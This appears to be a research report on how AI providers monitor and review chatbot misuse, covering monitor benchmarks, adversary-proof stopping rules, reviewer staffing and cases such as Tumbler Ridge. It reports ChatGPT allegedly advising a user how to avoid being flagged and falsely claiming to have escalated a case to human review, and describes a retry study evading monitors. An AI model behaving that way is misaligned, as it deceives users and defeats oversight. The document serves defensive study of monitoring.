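A flag raised after the harmful task is complete may help close an account, but it can't undo the task. Most tests of monitors don't account for when a flag is raised. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, collected about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work and, in the harmful ones, marked when the harm began and ended.

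A monitor's first flag counts as timely if it falls between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the action that achieves the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and passes on stolen passwords at message 68, so the window runs from 25 to 68. A flag at message 71 is too late, and a flag at message 1 is too early because nothing harmful has happened yet and a block would disrupt work that might be innocent.

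The benchmark's transcripts of users pursuing a harmful goal over several requests are closer to our subject than its prompt injection transcripts. The table gives results for four kinds of monitor, all run on the same small model, Gemma 4, with false positives limited to 10%.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Recall | Timely flags, best threshold | Timely flags, threshold set beforehand |
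|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole conversation so far | The purpose of the requests | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Passages selected from the conversation | The selected passages | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

Reading the history raised recall from 78% to well over 90% but improved timing much less. The fourth column uses the threshold that worked best for timing on the test data, which no provider could know in advance. With a threshold chosen beforehand, the monitor that read only the current message did better on timing than two of the three that read the history.

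Nearly all the mistimed flags were early, and many of those were reasonable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a forged document, which the benchmark by design counts as coming before the start of harm. Two flagged steps that were already harmful, and only one had no good reason. A provider might welcome such early flags if they led to a closer look rather than straight to a ban.

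A false-positive limit of 10% is also high. With 9,900 harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones, it allows 990 false alarms, while the monitor with the highest recall would correctly flag at most 96 conversations. At that limit, about 91% of its flags would be false alarms.

The benchmark also includes a small study of retries. A language model reworded parts of transcripts that a monitor had already flagged, and after each failure it was told where and why the monitor had flagged the new version. Each test used 40 transcripts, with five tries per transcript. In every test, the model got at most five of the 40 past the monitor with the harmful content intact, and it had no new successes after the second try.

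The study is too limited to show that persistence is useless against a monitor that follows the whole conversation. Because the transcripts were fixed, the attacking model could change the words around the agent's actions but couldn't make the agent act differently, as a live user could. There were also only about 690 tries after the second round across all six tests. None succeeded, but that is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4% per try. At that rate, about a third of requests would get through within 100 tries.

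### What live monitoring can guarantee

All the results so far are averages over particular attacks, and the next attacker may behave differently. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, examines what a provider can guarantee against any possible behaviour. The study covers robots and AI agents that an adversary tampers with, not chatbot users, but its argument about timing is general enough to be relevant here.

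Consider an adversary who does nothing until a system has passed its safety test. Everything that the tester observes is then exactly what an untouched system would have produced, so no test can tell the two apart, however long or clever it is. Making the test stricter doesn't help unless it also fails more untouched systems. If the tester passes untouched systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and nobody watches the next H uses, the adversary can cause at least

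H(v − p)(1 − γ)

extra harmful events on average. Here v is the rate of harmful events under attack and p the ordinary rate. The total grows in proportion to H, so twice as much use means twice as much harm. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a way past the safeguards that nobody tries until after release.

Monitoring during use changes this because the adversary can't act without adding to the record. Singh's monitor counts the harmful events K in the first t uses and calculates

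M = (1/H) Σ (r/p₀)^K × ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K),

where p₀ is the highest rate that the provider accepts as normal, and the sum runs over H evenly spaced higher rates r. Each term measures how much better the record fits the higher rate than the accepted one. When M reaches 1/α, the system stops permanently. If the true rate stays at or below p₀, the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is at most α.

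The monitor considers many possible rates because an adversary could exploit a monitor built around a single one, by keeping the rate of harmful events above p₀ but too low to trigger an alarm. With the full range, the number of harmful events above the accepted rate can never exceed

√(½H(ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀))) + 1

for any period of at least eight uses. This holds for every possible sequence of events, even if the adversary knows the rule and watches M change. The limit grows roughly with the square root of H, so the permitted excess per use shrinks as the period gets longer.

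The table compares the two situations, taking 2% as both the ordinary and the accepted rate, 10% as the rate under attack, and 5% for α and γ.

| Uses after release | Extra events an adversary can cause after a test alone | Upper limit with live monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76 | 106 |
| 10,000 | 760 | 351 |
| 100,000 | 7,600 | 1,158 |

In this example, the guarantee doesn't help over 1,000 uses, because even the unmonitored adversary causes fewer extra events than the guarantee allows. It becomes valuable over long periods. The actual number of events under monitoring can also be far below the limit.

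Singh tested the monitor in a simulation with 48 runs of 24 tasks each, against an adversary who could see the monitor's current value. Violations fell from 12.00 per run to 3.81, and the monitor stopped 45 of the 48 runs. Stopping runs early reduced the number of tasks carried out per run from 24 to 12.21. If the rate of violations per task had stayed the same, this alone would have reduced violations to about 6.1 per run, so most of the improvement came from ending the runs. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack, but its false-alarm rate could still be up to about 6%.

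The guarantee is hard to apply to a chatbot because it requires a reliable record of every harmful event. A chatbot provider is likely to miss a harmful answer that slips past all the safeguards, which leaves K too low. The provider could count flagged attempts instead, but the guarantee would then limit only flagged attempts, not successful ones. The stop must also be permanent, but a banned user who opens a new account starts again with K at zero and the full allowance.

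### Innocent retries, private histories and new accounts

Refused users who ask again are often innocent, and on some of the assumptions considered earlier, most of them are. A monitor that only counted refusals would therefore count a model's mistakes as evidence against its users. The people whose harmless requests the model refused most often would look the most suspicious, and each attempt to explain themselves would make them look more so.

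Pramod and colleagues found a related problem when they tested monitors on versions of their harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. The monitor that judged the purpose of the requests flagged 95% of these, and often treated the refusal itself as suspicious. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% with most of the models tested. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because the refusal had already prevented the harm.

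Some of those flags would be useful against a persistent user, because a stateful monitor should remember refused harmful requests. But the monitor needs to record what the user asked for and how dangerous the request was, not just that the model refused, since the model may have refused a harmless request.

Grouping requests by meaning creates another risk for innocent people. The software may put a nursing student's question about overdoses in the same cluster as requests from someone planning a poisoning, and the stranger's messages then count as evidence against the student. The language model that reads the cluster may distinguish the two people, but it has little evidence for doing so if their requests are worded alike.

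Histories can also contain private information about people's health, work and relationships, and a stateful monitor requires the provider to keep some of it and search it for signs of wrongdoing. Storing only scores would reveal less, but both monitors by Brown's teams depend on a language model rereading the earlier messages. Deleting records sooner protects users but leaves the monitor less history to check. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance and warn against taking their high detection scores as a sign that such monitors are ready to control real traffic.

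The hardest problem is telling which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that detection weakens when a provider can't make that link, but that stronger identity checks reduce users' access and privacy. In the example with a ban at the third flag, a user with five accounts has a 42% chance of success if the provider links them and a 94% chance if it doesn't.

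## How are human reviewers combined with automated filters?

Stateful monitors can connect a user's attempts, but those researchers have tested raise too many false alarms to control accounts unsupervised. A provider can instead let software make urgent decisions that do little damage when wrong, such as withholding one answer, and leave bans and police reports to people. How well this works depends largely on how many cases the software sends to reviewers and what a user can do while a case awaits review.

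### From a refused request to a decision

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to read a neighbour's private messages, gets a refusal and rewords the request several times. A combined process would handle the case in seven steps:

1. Block: a filter stops the request or the answer while the user waits.
2. Log: the provider stores the request, the reply, the filter's score and the account name. It keeps failed attempts too, because the later steps depend on them.
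3. Score the history: a stateful monitor rates the new attempt together with the earlier ones.
4. Triage: software dismisses the weakest cases and sorts the rest by urgency.
5. Human decision: a reviewer reads the case, then dismisses it, confirms a violation or passes it to a specialist.
6. Action: the provider lifts any restriction, warns the user, suspends or closes the account, or contacts the police.
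7. Correction: engineers use the reviewer's verdict to improve the filter.

The correction doesn't always require new training. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how platforms use language models against abuse, describes a system called LLM-Sentry. Its reviewers keep adding to a library of harmful and harmless prompts that the system uses to detect jailbreak attempts, so it can adapt to a new attack without retraining. The harmless prompts are examples of requests that the filter might otherwise block by mistake.

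### What a reviewer can find out

The filter in the first step saw only one message. A reviewer can open the earlier conversations and check whether the user's explanation fits them. If a user claims to be a parent worried about messages between a neighbour and their child, neither the filter nor the reviewer can verify that. But the claim is more credible if the user was already writing about the child months before the refusal than if they first mentioned the child after four other stories had failed.

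A language model can make some of these comparisons too, as the better stateful monitors do. A reviewer can also look beyond the conversation, for instance by checking whether a new account shares a payment card or device with one the provider recently closed. Interpreting such links takes judgment, because families share computers and a library's computers may have hundreds of users.

Linking a user's repeated attempts is harder when people reach the model through another company's app, since the provider may see only that company's account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, advises them to send a stable identifier for each user, made by hashing the email address or username into a code that hides the original. The provider can then recognize repeated attempts by one person without learning who the person is.

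A reviewer can also judge whether a threat is credible enough to justify banning the user or calling the police. But the reviewer has only text to go on. A new account has no history to read, and a careful liar can keep a story consistent.

### How many reviewers it takes

If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 900 harmful conversations and 99,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of these 100,890 flags are correct. At five minutes a case, reviewing each day's flags takes about 8,400 hours, or 1,051 reviewers working eight hours each.

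A second automated check that keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones would pass on 855 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. About 19 reviewers could read these, and nearly half of the conversations they read would be harmful. But the second check would wrongly discard 45 harmful conversations, in addition to the 100 that the first monitor missed.

This result depends on the second check clearing the first monitor's false alarms as reliably as it clears ordinary harmless conversations. The tests of layered safeguards give reason to doubt that, because the layers often failed on the same requests. The first monitor's false alarms are mostly conversations about things such as crime novels and toxicology homework, which the second check may well flag too. If it kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, almost six times as many reviewers would be needed.

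| Process | Cases per day for reviewers | Share that are harmful | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One automated check | 100,890 | 0.9% | 1,051 |
| Second check keeps 1% of false flags | 1,855 | 46% | 19 |
| Second check keeps 10% of false flags | 10,854 | 7.9% | 113 |

Two checks that make the same errors also miss harmful conversations. If both look for the same alarming words, the second is likely to discard harmful requests that contain few of them.

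All these staff numbers are too low. People work about five days a week and the chatbot runs for seven, so having 19 reviewers on duty requires about 27 on the payroll. Five minutes is also very short, because a person reading 250 words a minute would get through only 1,250 words, which may not cover one long conversation, let alone the whole history. If 5% of the 1,855 cases needed a two-hour investigation, those cases would occupy 23 more reviewers.

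False alarms account for nearly all of the reviewers' workload. With a single automated check, halving the false-positive rate to 0.5% would cut the number of reviewers needed from 1,051 to 530. Raising recall from 90% to 95% would catch 50 more harmful conversations a day and add about half of one reviewer's workload.

OpenAI has published one real example of such a gain, for images instead of conversations. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, reports that the company's new detector of child sexual abuse images flagged 48% fewer images for review than its existing system while finding roughly as many abusive ones. The flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, as those figures imply. These are OpenAI's own early results. Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026) reports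 that reviewers at fal, an outside customer, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.

### What a user can do while a case waits

Suppose the user has drawn a flag, and a reviewer will get to it in a day. If the user makes 20 more attempts in that time and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

The risk depends on how many attempts the user can make before a reviewer decides, not on how many hours the review takes. If the user makes only five, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is about 10%. If the user has a program that sends 200, the chance is 98%, and no human reviewer could decide quickly enough to prevent this.

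Queues also grow easily. One reviewer can handle 96 five-minute cases in a working day, so 20 reviewers can handle 1,920, just above the 1,855 that arrive. If news of a jailbreak doubled the number of cases for one day, the reviewers would finish it 1,790 cases behind. They could clear only 65 extra cases a day after that, so catching up would take about four weeks. A team of 25 would catch up in less than three days. A provider that hires for the average day will therefore be slow to review cases when many people are trying the same new method.

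The provider can reduce the damage by restricting the account until a reviewer decides. Suppose all 855 harmful cases came from different users, who each made 20 more attempts while awaiting review. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, about 280 of these users would succeed. Pausing every account in the queue would prevent this on those accounts, but would lock out about 1,000 innocent users a day. The provider could instead apply stricter filters to these accounts. If that cut the chance per attempt to 0.5%, about 80 of the 855 would succeed, and the innocent users could keep working with a chatbot that refuses more often.

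### Which harms can wait for a person

Whether to block an answer before anyone has reviewed it depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that the flag is correct, h the harm if the user gets the answer, d the share of that harm that will happen before a reviewer decides, and c the cost of blocking a harmless request. Immediate blocking is worthwhile if

q × d × h > (1 − q) × c.

For a flag from the first monitor in the example, q is 0.9%, so the harm that a reviewer would come too late to prevent has to be at least 111 times as bad as a mistaken block. After the second check, it only has to be about 1.2 times as bad. No one can measure h and c exactly, but for many harms a rough estimate is enough to decide. Blocking a chemistry student's question wastes some of the student's time and annoys them, while giving someone usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands is far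 more than 111 times as bad. In that case d is close to 1, because nobody can take the instructions back.

Fraud is different because someone running a scam with a chatbot's help may need hundreds of messages. One more answer adds little, and a reviewer who closes the account the next day still prevents most of the harm. If only a tenth of the harm happens during the wait, the total harm has to be ten times as large to justify immediate blocking as it would if all of it happened during the wait.

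| Request | When the harm happens | What to do at once | What a reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a mass-casualty weapon | Once the user has the answer | Block, even at the cost of many false alarms | What happens to the account |
| Sexual images of children | When the model makes the image | Block | Closure, and a report to the authorities |
| Scam messages in bulk | Gradually, over many answers | Block the clear cases | Whether to close the account and others linked to it |
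| Help with a threat against a named person | Outside the chat, possibly within hours | Block, and move the case to the front of the queue | Whether the threat is credible enough for the police |
| Crude or insulting text | When the user passes it on, usually with little damage | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, except where the text is part of a campaign |

A threat against a named person needs both a fast filter and a fast reviewer, because the danger continues after the chatbot refuses. The user may be able to carry out the threat without its help.

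The same inequality is why providers shouldn't leave bans to the filter. Losing an account harms an innocent user far more than losing one answer, so c is much larger, and q must be much higher before a ban is worthwhile. A human reviewer can raise q if they have time to read the case.

### How language models help reviewers

A language model can shorten a long history to a summary that a person can read in five minutes. Kath and colleagues describe models that summarise long evidence, such as comment threads, and draft explanations of a decision based on the platform's rules. This can make decisions more consistent and give users better reasons when they appeal.

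A summary can also leave out evidence the reviewer needs. Kath and colleagues cite work by Meguellati (2025), who found that language models often cleaned up or censored abusive expressions when explaining a text, which removed the cues that made it abusive. A reviewer who read only such a summary might dismiss a harmful case. The risk is greater when a user rewords a refused request, because the evidence may be in small differences between versions that a summary reduces to "the user repeated the question". Showing the reviewer the original messages next to the summary would help.

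Models also differ in how readily they label something abusive. According to Zhang (2025), as summarised in the survey, models trained mainly to follow instructions labelled too little as abusive, while models with further training on human preferences, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too much. A provider that replaces its triage model may therefore see the queue grow or shrink even though users' behaviour hasn't changed.

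Comparing a model's labels with people's can reveal the model's errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, does this. Each day, the company estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a sample of posts and gives its reason and confidence for each label. Before Pinterest uses the model for a given rule, the model must do well enough on examples labelled by experts, and its estimates must agree closely enough with the majority view of three human labellers. Pinterest then continues the checks on random samples. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with the model is about 15 times as fast as purely human review and costs less than a tenth as much, with decisions of comparable quality.

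They also give a formula for how labelling errors distort the result. If θ is the true share of violations, r the model's recall and f its false-positive rate, the model will report a share of

rθ + f(1 − θ).

When violations are rare, false positives make up most of the measured share. The chatbot in the staffing example has a true share of 0.01%. A model with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give an estimate of 0.109%, almost 11 times the true share.

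If the provider knows r and f, it can calculate the true share from the reported one, but it needs a very precise value for f. If the provider in the example believed that f was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, its corrected estimate would be more than twice the true share. If it believed that f was 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. To estimate f to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 384,000 harmless conversations. For rare harms, human checks on a small sample can therefore reveal a badly biased model but can't produce a reliable count.

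Finding the harmful conversations that the monitor missed is just as hard. In the example, there are 100 of them among 9.9 million unflagged conversations, or one in 99,000. Reviewers who read 1,000 random unflagged conversations a day would find one about every three months. Pinterest addresses this by sampling posts with more views and higher risk scores more often, then weighting each sampled post in the estimate in inverse proportion to its chance of being chosen. If a similar method made harmful conversations 50 times as likely to be sampled, reviewers would find one about every two days.

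Because the risk scores come from existing safety software, a wording that got past the filter may have a low score and so be less likely to enter the sample. Pinterest sets a minimum so that every post has some chance of selection, but the chance of sampling a rare wording may still be tiny.

Dobi and colleagues found that few of the model's false positives were innocuous, and most were borderline posts close to what the rules forbid. That is reassuring for a platform that wants to measure what its users see, but less so for a chatbot provider making decisions about individuals, because a person whose conversation comes close to breaking the rules still hasn't broken them.

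Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Kath and colleagues cite research in which people agreed only moderately on whether subtly abusive statements were harmful, and labellers' psychological traits affected their verdicts. A reviewer who has seen the model's verdict may also lean towards it, and then the two verdicts are no longer independent checks on each other. The provider could test for this by hiding the model's verdict in a random share of cases and comparing reviewers' decisions with and without it.

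### What companies publish about the process

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April and mainly about violence, gives the fullest official description. Automated systems look for suspicious activity using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which recognises known files by a digital fingerprint. Trained staff then assess the flagged account or conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for more detailed review.

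OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately when a violation calls for a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. OpenAI also forbids attempts to get around its safeguards, so rewording a harmful request can itself be a violation. The company says it is still working on hard cases, including people who repeatedly try to misuse its services.

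OpenAI's description contains no figures, so it doesn't show how many reviewers the company has, how long a flagged case waits, how often reviewers reject a flag or how many appeals succeed. Taken literally, it means a person assesses every flag, which would require more than 1,000 reviewers in the staffing example. For 20 reviewers to be enough, a single automated check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. OpenAI may have a very accurate monitor, a very large staff or an automated triage stage that it doesn't describe, and outsiders can't tell which.

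Some of this may change, because on 30 October 2026 OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of chats its software ended or the error rate of its age estimates.

OpenAI's description doesn't establish how other companies work. Anthropic's research on Constitutional Classifiers covers the automated part of the process in detail, but it is about blocking answers and doesn't show how Anthropic's staff make decisions about accounts. Kumari reports that Anthropic and Google worked with OpenAI to commission guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses child sexual abuse. This guidance matters for innocent users because a victim's description of abuse may contain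 the same words as an offender's request. It doesn't show how long a case waits at Anthropic or Google, or who makes the decision.

### Responses that grow with persistence

A provider needs responses milder than a ban, because many people who repeat a refused request are innocent. The harsher the response, the later in the process it should come. In the staffing example, if each conversation comes from a different user, acting on the first monitor's flag affects about 100,000 innocent people a day. Waiting for the second check reduces that to about 1,000. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of those, waiting for their decision would reduce it to 50.

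The mildest response is a partial answer. OpenAI's models are supposed to discuss violence for historical or educational reasons but omit operational detail. Honest users seem to tolerate this fairly well. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, general information drew far fewer negative reactions than a flat refusal. OpenAI's October measures extend this approach by having ChatGPT give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used. In *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, Constantin (2026) quotes the company as saying that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Users therefore gain nothing by inventing a cover story, but a historian with a good reason also can't get the detail from ChatGPT by explaining it.

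According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will respond more conservatively with information that people could misuse if recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI hasn't defined those signs. This approach is well suited to users who reword a request, because their earlier chats still count when they start a new one. The harm to honest users is small but hard to notice. Someone who wrote a violent story on Monday may get vaguer answers on Tuesday without knowing why, and they can't appeal a restriction they don't know about.

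ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. Ending one chat achieves little, because the user can start another. If ChatGPT ends several, OpenAI may pause the account. The company hasn't said how many it takes, which matters for heavy users. If the software wrongly ended one chat in 1,000 at random, a person with 1,000 chats would have a 26% chance of having at least two wrongly ended. In practice, the errors would fall mostly on people who write about violence for innocent reasons, such as novelists and victims.

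OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, a post of 16 November 2026, announces measures to interrupt behaviour involving child sexual abuse material and direct people to help. ChatGPT shows a warning, ends the conversation and hides it from the user's history. Infobae and Kumari both report that the account is also paused for 24 hours, and that repeated violations lead to longer suspensions, closure and a report to the authorities. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports instead that OpenAI suspends accounts only in some cases and hasn't set a standard period.

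A warning takes little of an honest user's time, but the accusation is upsetting, particularly for a victim who was asking for help. A short suspension is also hard to contest. Users can appeal, but Business Today notes that an appeal doesn't restore access automatically. If the suspension lasts one day and the appeal takes two, a successful appeal only clears the user's record. That still helps, because the next violation could bring a harsher penalty.

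The suspension applies to the account, but people can also use ChatGPT without signing in. Signed-out users may see the same warnings, though a provider has much less information for linking their attempts. The measures also exclude business and education workspaces, voice mode and the desktop apps, so the response to a repeated request depends partly on where the user makes it.

Verified access means that users get some answers only after proving something about themselves. OpenAI uses it for age. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat users as under 18 when it wasn't confident of their age, and let adults prove otherwise. Under the October measures, teenagers are denied practical information about weapons even when nothing suggests violent intent, so an adult misclassified as a teenager has to verify their age or accept the restrictions. Some people have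 no suitable document, and others won't want to link their identity to private conversations. The check also has limited value against misuse, because it doesn't show what a user intends. An identity check would do more against persistent users, but it would intrude more on privacy.

Referral to the police is the last resort. Unlike the other responses, it can address a danger that continues after the user leaves the chatbot, but it can also do the most harm to an innocent person. A provider can reopen an account within minutes of a successful appeal, whereas it can't undo a police search or an arrest. A reviewer therefore needs stronger evidence for a referral than for a suspension, and often has less time to gather it because someone may be in danger now.

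## Where has human review fallen short?

OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, after a human review, the company closed the account but decided not to contact the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself.

Much of what the public knows about the review comes from unnamed employees and undecided lawsuits, so this section starts with what OpenAI has confirmed.

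### The Tumbler Ridge case

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the review in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but concluded that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning". The flagged chats were about scenarios involving gun violence, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief for the Canadian government, that the software flagged the user's conversations several times that month.

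O'Leary gave only the company's final decision. Mint, an Indian newspaper, relays a Wall Street Journal report that cites people familiar with the matter. They said employees saw several days of writing about gun violence as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. British Columbia's lawsuit against the company similarly alleges that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's national police, and that leaders refused. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that no court has tested the allegations. The province may also have relied on the same press reports, in which case its version isn't independent confirmation.

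Van Rootselaar opened a second account after OpenAI banned her, even though the company had a system for spotting banned users who return. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered the account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises two reports by the US magazine Mother Jones on her chats in the months before the attack. ChatGPT reportedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, advised her on how to avoid being flagged, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made. If any of this happened on the second account, OpenAI missed another chance to notice her. The advice on avoiding flags is especially relevant to persistent users, since it would mean the model was helping her evade the monitoring of its chats.

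Several months before the shooting, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, and relaxed its criteria so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. After the shooting, the company promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds its software uses. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police.

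O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if the company found it today. This is weak evidence that the new criteria work, because anyone who judges the file now knows what happened next. A better test would mix the file with similar ones and give them all to reviewers who don't know which user went on to kill.

The courts may settle some of the disputed facts. CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026) describes a claim from March, and by the time the province sued in September there were 37 other US lawsuits. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It also tried to keep the chat logs secret, but a federal judge refused on 3 December and allowed only narrow redactions, such as guidance on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders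 release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should show what material the reviewers had, but not what they recommended or why leaders disagreed.

### A rule that reviewers and leaders read differently

Staff reportedly disagreed about more than one user. Mint describes a meeting the same summer where staff from several departments discussed about ten cases to decide when to call the police. Investigators wanted far more referrals than the roughly 15 to 30 that OpenAI typically made each year, and the legal team wanted more privacy for users.

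OpenAI told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school, with ChatGPT playing along, and uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, the Texas teenager hasn't hurt anyone, but that doesn't show that the decision was right. If one in 20 teenagers with such a history went on to attack, not reporting them would still look harmless afterwards in 19 cases out of 20.

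At the time of the June ban, OpenAI's threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A risk can be credible without being imminent. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers could have been right that the danger was credible, and the leaders right that nothing suggested an attack within days. Requiring imminence suits an emergency call but works badly for someone whose plans develop over months. OpenAI kept both words in its April 2026 description of the process, so the more flexible criteria haven't removed this difficulty.

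It also matters who applies the rule. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, OpenAI's Brian Fishman told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make the judgment calls. If so, the people who read the conversations don't make those decisions. The account comes from a news aggregator and misdates the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

### Conversations that no reviewer reads

Human reviewers can't act on a conversation they never see. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user called Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. This went on for nearly a month. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Brooks tried and failed to get a human to look at his case, though he was not rewording refused requests.

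When he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT claimed to be escalating the conversation and, a few hours later, that the case was marked for human review as a serious incident. It had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automated systems have flagged a chat. A false promise like this can be worse than no answer, because a user who thinks help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere.

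Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He wrote back twice with more detail, but the responses still didn't address what he had reported.

Adler also found, in an analysis after the event, that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that software could have picked out the conversation for a reviewer, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was running those tools on it in May or that any employee saw a warning. A monitor that looked only for misconduct by users might have found nothing wrong, because the flagged messages were ChatGPT's.

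### Bans that come after the answers

Human review may come too late to keep dangerous information from users. The Ukrainian outlet ITnews reports that hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons after OpenAI updated its models in summer 2025. ChatGPT reportedly gave step-by-step instructions that specialists considered dangerously accurate. OpenAI closed the accounts but didn't pass the users' details to the police.

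This account is short and second-hand, and it doesn't cite the original reporting, so it deserves caution. It gives no figure for how many users got instructions, and some of the hundreds of users were presumably students, novelists or people testing the safeguards. But if the account is right, the bans came too late to prevent the main harm.

A banned user could also continue elsewhere. People sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and ITnews cites Cisco research in which five messages or fewer were enough to get past the safeguards of large models. Reporting every user to the police would have involved many innocent people, but OpenAI reported none, so anyone who was serious lost only an account.

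### Five places where review can fail

These cases need different remedies. Suppose a user is planning serious harm, and let S be the chance that human review prevents it. Then

S = m × r × a × t × h,

where each letter is the chance that one step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did.

| Step | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m: the case reaches a reviewer | No one looks | OpenAI learned of the second Tumbler Ridge account only after the attack |
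| r: the reviewer recognises the danger | The reviewer misjudges the case, or two reviewers disagree | OpenAI's staff reportedly disagreed over about ten test cases |
| a: the company approves a suitable action | The rule is unclear, or leaders overrule reviewers | Leaders reportedly refused to refer the Tumbler Ridge and Texas users |
| t: the action comes before the harm | Someone looks too late | Users reportedly had instructions for biological weapons before OpenAI banned them |
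| h: the action holds | The user comes back | Van Rootselaar opened a second account |

Review can often fail even when each of its five steps is fairly reliable. If, to use invented figures, the steps succeed 90%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 80% of the time, review prevents only 36% of the harm. A monitor that never missed a case would raise this to 40%, while acting in time in every case would raise it to 52%. A company should therefore find out which step is weakest before it buys a better monitor or hires more reviewers.

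For the June account, most of the evidence suggests the failure was in the last three steps. The software flagged the account and, according to the employees, the reviewers recognised the danger. The company then banned the account but made no referral, and the ban failed.

### What the referral numbers leave out

OpenAI now refers many more people to the police. Employees reportedly described 15 to 30 referrals in a whole year, but the company counted more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a pace of more than 800 a year.

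The two figures may not count the same thing. The older one comes from unnamed sources through the press, and the newer one from OpenAI. HeadTopics reports that the 200 concerned credible and imminent attack plans. But Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown, and that one of the two news stories OpenAI linked to as support was about cyberstalking. The number of users may also have changed. Some of the rise probably comes from the looser criteria, since a lower threshold produces more referrals even if users behave as before.

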